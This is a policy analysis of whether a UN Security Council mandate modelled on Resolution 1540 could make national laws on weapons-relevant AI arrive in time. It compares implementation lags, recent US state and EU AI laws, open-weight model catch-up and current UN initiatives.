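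Existing weapons bans need no update for AI. A law against making biological weapons applies whether the maker learned the method from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. In 2016, 129 states had a recorded law of this kind, and 161 had one for chemical weapons. Suppose Orvania's 2008 statute bans making biological weapons and attempting to make them. If a group there used an open-weight model to plan the production of a pathogen, prosecutors could charge its members with an attempt. Attempt offences matter most for prevention because police can act on them before anyone has a weapon.

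A vote would change little in those 129 states, whose laws already apply, and would not supply the missing law in the other 64. The bans also fit users much better than suppliers. Criminal law generally treats people as accomplices only if they knew or intended something about the crime, so a developer who publishes a model without knowing who will download it would probably not be an accomplice.

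That gap is the reason for rules aimed at developers. Before releasing a model, a developer decides what to leave out of the training data, which questions to block and whether to publish the weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the safeguards required by one country's law can protect people everywhere, because they apply to users in every country.

Controls on downloads and hosting lack this advantage. If one country bans a file, users can download it from a server in another. Buyers of laboratory supplies could similarly go through states with weak controls, as the Khan network did for nuclear technology. Most states had no recorded control list for biological materials in 2016, so new duties on supplies would add to a backlog of duties not yet implemented.

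But supply controls go out of date more slowly than rules about models. Someone who wants to grow bacteria in 2031 will need much the same equipment as today, so a licensing law passed that year would still be useful. A rule written around the leading models of 2026 would no longer be useful by then.

### A mandate adopted today

Suppose the Council voted on 5 December 2026 to require every state to pass laws on weapons-relevant AI. The table covers three cases, in which a typical state needs two, five or ten years to do so. Chile considered two years realistic in 2004. Five years is within the range for how long it took half of UN members to adopt laws against making biological weapons, and the Philippines took slightly more than ten years to pass its statute.

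The other rows assume that AI development continues at its recent pace. Anthropic released a major model every 33 days between May and November 2026. Its judgement of the weapons risk changed twice in the 18 months or so after its May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4, or about once every nine months. For open-weight models, the table uses delays of four and seven months. A "catch-up" occurs when an open-weight model matches the model that was leading at the time of the previous catch-up. The counts include only completed cycles.

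| | Two-year lag | Five-year lag | Ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws in place | December 2028 | December 2031 | December 2036 |
| Major releases by one developer | 22 | 55 | 110 |
| Changes in that developer's risk judgement | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Open-weight catch-ups, four-month delay | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Open-weight catch-ups, seven-month delay | 3 | 8 | 17 |

On these assumptions, anyone would be able to download the equivalent of today's leading model starting sometime between April and July 2027. National laws would come too late for that under all three lags. Even with a two-year lag, which would be faster than most implementation of Resolution 1540, the law would arrive 17 to 20 months late. A shorter lag would still help with later models. If downloadable models take four months to catch up with leading ones, cutting the lag from ten years to two would mean 24 fewer catch-ups before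 a law is in place.

The row for Anthropic's risk judgement is the most relevant to legislators, because most of the company's releases did not change that judgement. It is also the least certain, because it rests on two changes at one company. The ten-year column is simple arithmetic, not a forecast of AI in 2036.

The example also leaves out the time spent on negotiations. If they took as long as those on Resolution 1540, the laws in every column would come about seven months later.

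### A few fast laws instead of 193 slow ones

The example wrongly treats every country as equally important for regulating AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a law there could do more about the leading closed models than laws in a hundred countries without a major developer. It could also take effect without waiting for those countries to pass theirs.

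The Council has already accepted a similar idea for weapons materials. In Resolution 2325, adopted in December 2016, it urged the 1540 Committee to consider each state's ability to make and export sensitive materials, so that effort goes where states need it most. The Council added that this should not affect the need for every state to implement all the duties. New Zealand's foreign minister told the Council the same day that it was neither sensible nor realistic to give Tuvalu or Nauru the same administrative burden as France, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)* (2016).

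Recent AI laws give some idea of how quickly a few jurisdictions can act.

| Law | Signed or in force | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force August 2024 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, after a postponement |

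California took about three months to go from signature to a working duty, and New York will have taken about a year. The Philippines took almost five years to go from its export control statute to its first permit. Of the intervals in the table, only California's is shorter than the four months that open-weight models take to catch up.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the duties in two US state laws. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual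 independent audits of large developers.

Part of the speed comes from how little these laws require. Most of the duties concern disclosure, and a company that already has a safety framework can publish it in a few weeks. States also sent their first reports under Resolution 1540 quickly, but those reports turned out to be poor evidence of working controls. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But none of the duties described here limits a model's capabilities or stops a company from publishing the model's weights. The American laws are also state laws, so Congress could override them with a weaker federal law.

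A well-staffed legislature can also miss its own dates, as the EU's did with the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules were due to apply.

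This delay has little direct effect on weapons risk, because "high-risk" in the Act mostly refers to uses such as hiring, education and policing. Separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The delay does show that a date fixed in statute can move when companies and regulators are not ready, even after governments have adopted the law.

The few-states argument therefore shows that AI laws need not be as slow as the laws under Resolution 1540. For closed models, a handful of legislatures can act within a year or two. They may not require enough, however, and the laws passed so far require fairly little.

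### Open-weight models and weak jurisdictions

The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can copy. Chinese developers make some of the best ones, including GLM-5.2, and a California or New York law would be hard to enforce against a developer that does no business there. The "few countries" would have to include at least China, and probably France, where Mistral publishes open models.

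After a model's release, the developer's location matters less each month, because anyone can run the model in a country with no AI law. The number of states whose laws matter therefore grows from a handful while a company is training the model to nearly all once an equivalent model runs on ordinary computers.

Countries with weak controls are more of a problem for hosting AI models than for developing them. Smugglers could switch to Malaysian ports when Dubai tightened its controls because they needed only a ship and a buyer. A leading AI developer needs data centres, advanced chips and specialised staff, which it cannot easily move to a country with looser rules. Copying a finished model to a server abroad is easy by comparison.

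This limits what fast laws in a few states can achieve. Laws that cover only closed models protect against a given level of ability only until an open-weight model matches it, currently about four to seven months later. To extend that period, the same states would have to delay or prevent the publication of such models' weights. Every other country with a capable open-weight developer would have to do the same, because one government that declined could undo much of the effect.

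Having a few months before the open-weight model appears may still help. Suppliers could use the time to tighten checks on customers, and governments could warn laboratories. But many states have no control list or working inspections, and they may have nobody to do this work.

### What the Council would add

If a few states can act alone, they do not need the Council's permission. The best reason to involve it is that each state may hesitate to burden its own companies while its rivals do nothing. In September 2026, Guterres made a similar point about slowing AI development, warning that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The same reasoning applies to any safeguard that adds expense or delay for a developer.

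A Chapter VII resolution would deal with uneven rules by binding the United States and China on the same day. It would not make their conduct verifiable unless they also agreed to inspections or some other check. Since either could veto the text, the Council could adopt it only after both had accepted the substance, and by then they could sign an agreement with each other instead. Going through the Council would mainly help by binding the other 191 UN members, including countries that might host models or where new developers might emerge.

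Resolution 1540 passed quickly partly because it demanded little new from the permanent members. A duty on AI developers would demand much more from two of them, the United States and China, because much of the work would fall on their companies. When executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-hosting company Hugging Face addressed the Council in September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). President Trump also brought technology executives together that month to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

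The new duties that could reduce the risk soonest would probably be the hardest to adopt. The Council could more easily agree to remind all states of the weapons bans and supply controls, but Resolution 1540 already requires most of them. This is a serious weakness in the case for an early AI mandate, and speeding up the Council's procedure would not fix it.

The Council could also act after the main AI powers. If the United States and China had each imposed safeguards on their own companies, both would have a commercial reason to want the same rules for competitors elsewhere, and a Council vote could then extend those safeguards to the rest of the world. This would give up the early legal duty, the Council's main attraction for those who value speed, but other states would have working laws to copy.

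### Does a fixed text go out of date?

A resolution that named particular models or test scores would soon be obsolete. Resolution 1540 avoided this problem by banning acts, such as making or acquiring a weapon, whatever the method. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that is on national control lists and could help someone make or use these weapons. A state could therefore add certain AI models to its list without a change to the resolution.

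The Council has also updated its instructions since 2004. It adopted Resolution 2325 unanimously and expressed concern that non-State actors might use "rapid advances in science, technology and international commerce" to obtain the weapons. Four of its paragraphs bear on new technology:

- Paragraph 7 calls upon states to take these advances into account when they implement Resolution 1540.
- Paragraph 8 asks the 1540 Committee to take note of them in its work.
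- Paragraph 13 encourages states to control intangible transfers of technology and information that could be used for the weapons.
- Paragraph 14 calls upon states without control lists to start developing them "at the earliest opportunity".

In an intangible transfer, such as emailing a design, nothing physical crosses a border. Downloading a model's weights is the same kind of transfer, so paragraph 13 comes close to addressing open-weight models, although the resolution never mentions AI. But the paragraph's language is weaker than elsewhere in the resolution. The Council "encourages" states to control such transfers "as appropriate", whereas it "decides" when the Committee must report.

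Speakers in the debate that followed the vote were already worried about the pace of technology. Deputy Secretary-General Jan Eliasson said that scientific advances had lowered the barriers to making biological weapons and that tools like Resolution 1540 had to stay fit for purpose. Brian Finlay, who led the Stimson Center, doubted that nine experts could keep up with the changing threat and the demands of 193 states. The UN's disarmament chief, Kim Won-soo, suggested that the Committee hold an open meeting on technologies that could be adapted as means of delivery and discuss self-regulation with industry.

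The Council did not go as far as some members wanted. New Zealand complained that the Council could not even agree to let the Committee offer help to states on its own initiative, because some members saw this as a threat to sovereignty. Britain regretted that the resolution did not give the Committee more tools, while China warned against measures that infringe on sovereignty. These disagreements resemble the later deadlock over the experts' travel. They concern who may press states to act, and a more modern text would not settle that question.

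Resolution 2325 is a good reply to the objection that Council texts cannot keep up with science, but it does little to keep national laws up to date. Five years after Novichok agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, fewer than half of the convention's parties had implemented the change nationally. An AI model on an international list could have many successors in that time. After Resolution 2325, the share of border and export controls on record rose from 43% in 2016 to 51% in 2022, but the figures do not show whether the resolution contributed.

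A general duty lasts longer than a detailed one but is harder to apply. A customs officer or prosecutor cannot do much with an instruction to take account of rapid advances in science. Someone still has to list the models, services or items to control and update the list as they change. National regulators can do this faster than parliaments if the statute lets them amend the list.

### Where UN and intergovernmental steps stand

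The Security Council has discussed AI regularly since July 2023 but has not adopted a binding mandate on it. The closest proposal to an AI version of Resolution 1540 came from Morocco at the Council's first open debate on AI, in September 2025. Morocco suggested that the Council consider a similar approach to AI capabilities in the hands of non-State actors and terrorist groups, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Russia questioned whether AI as a broad theme falls within the Council's mandate. Brazil had earlier warned that concentrating the discussion in the Council would treat AI too much as a security issue.

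By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members. To reach it, negotiators dropped references to expert advice and to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science, as well as language encouraging the Secretary-General to include scientific advances in his reports. Security Council Report concludes that members can agree on general language more easily than on practical steps, and expects this to complicate any future text on AI.

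Talks on a terrorism statement, which covered the wording on new technology, were also reportedly tense. Security Council members were due to adopt the presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years, on 11 September 2026 (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

The Council's newest step is an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March because interested members could set it up without a formal decision or full consensus. The group can keep members informed between debates, but it cannot create duties.

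Governments in the General Assembly disagree about the UN's role in AI governance even over non-binding texts. On 25 November, a committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, despite objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft would endorse the UN as a convenor of talks on civilian uses of AI (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). A week earlier in Geneva, around 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

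There is more intergovernmental activity on AI and security than agreement. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes intergovernmental work on the subject as growing in breadth and depth during 2025. The 1540 system is part of this growth. The UAE told the Security Council that non-State actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop the weapons covered by Resolution 1540, and asked governments and technology companies to work together on safeguards (undated statement, published by the UAE Mission to the UN).

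UNODA has started several projects on AI and Resolution 1540, none of which creates new duties. In September 2025 it joined British universities and officials in launching 1540 TechHorizon, an initiative on how emerging technologies affect the resolution (UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*). The participants discussed AI and intangible transfers at a symposium in June 2026. In May, UNODA updated its online course on the resolution, adding material on science and technology. Nearly 2,000 people had used the course since 2019.

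UNODA's most practical idea is an AI tool that would help national authorities identify controlled items and spot possible weapons risks. UNODA presented it to potential partners in November 2025 and was still looking for support in June 2026. The tool could help a small customs service with no specialist to examine a shipment of laboratory equipment. In Orvania, it might have helped officers recognise what the trader was exporting, but they would still have needed a control list and the authority to stop the shipment.

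Outside the UN, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China. The few-states argument depends on the right states taking part, and those two are the most important.

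At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called more broadly for UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

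A year would be fast for a treaty, though the Council negotiated Resolution 1540 in less time. Guterres cannot oblige governments to meet the deadline. He also will not be in office to press them, because he is stepping down after a decade as Secretary-General (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). His successor would have until November 2027 to get an agreement. Open-weight models are likely to have matched today's leading models several months before then.
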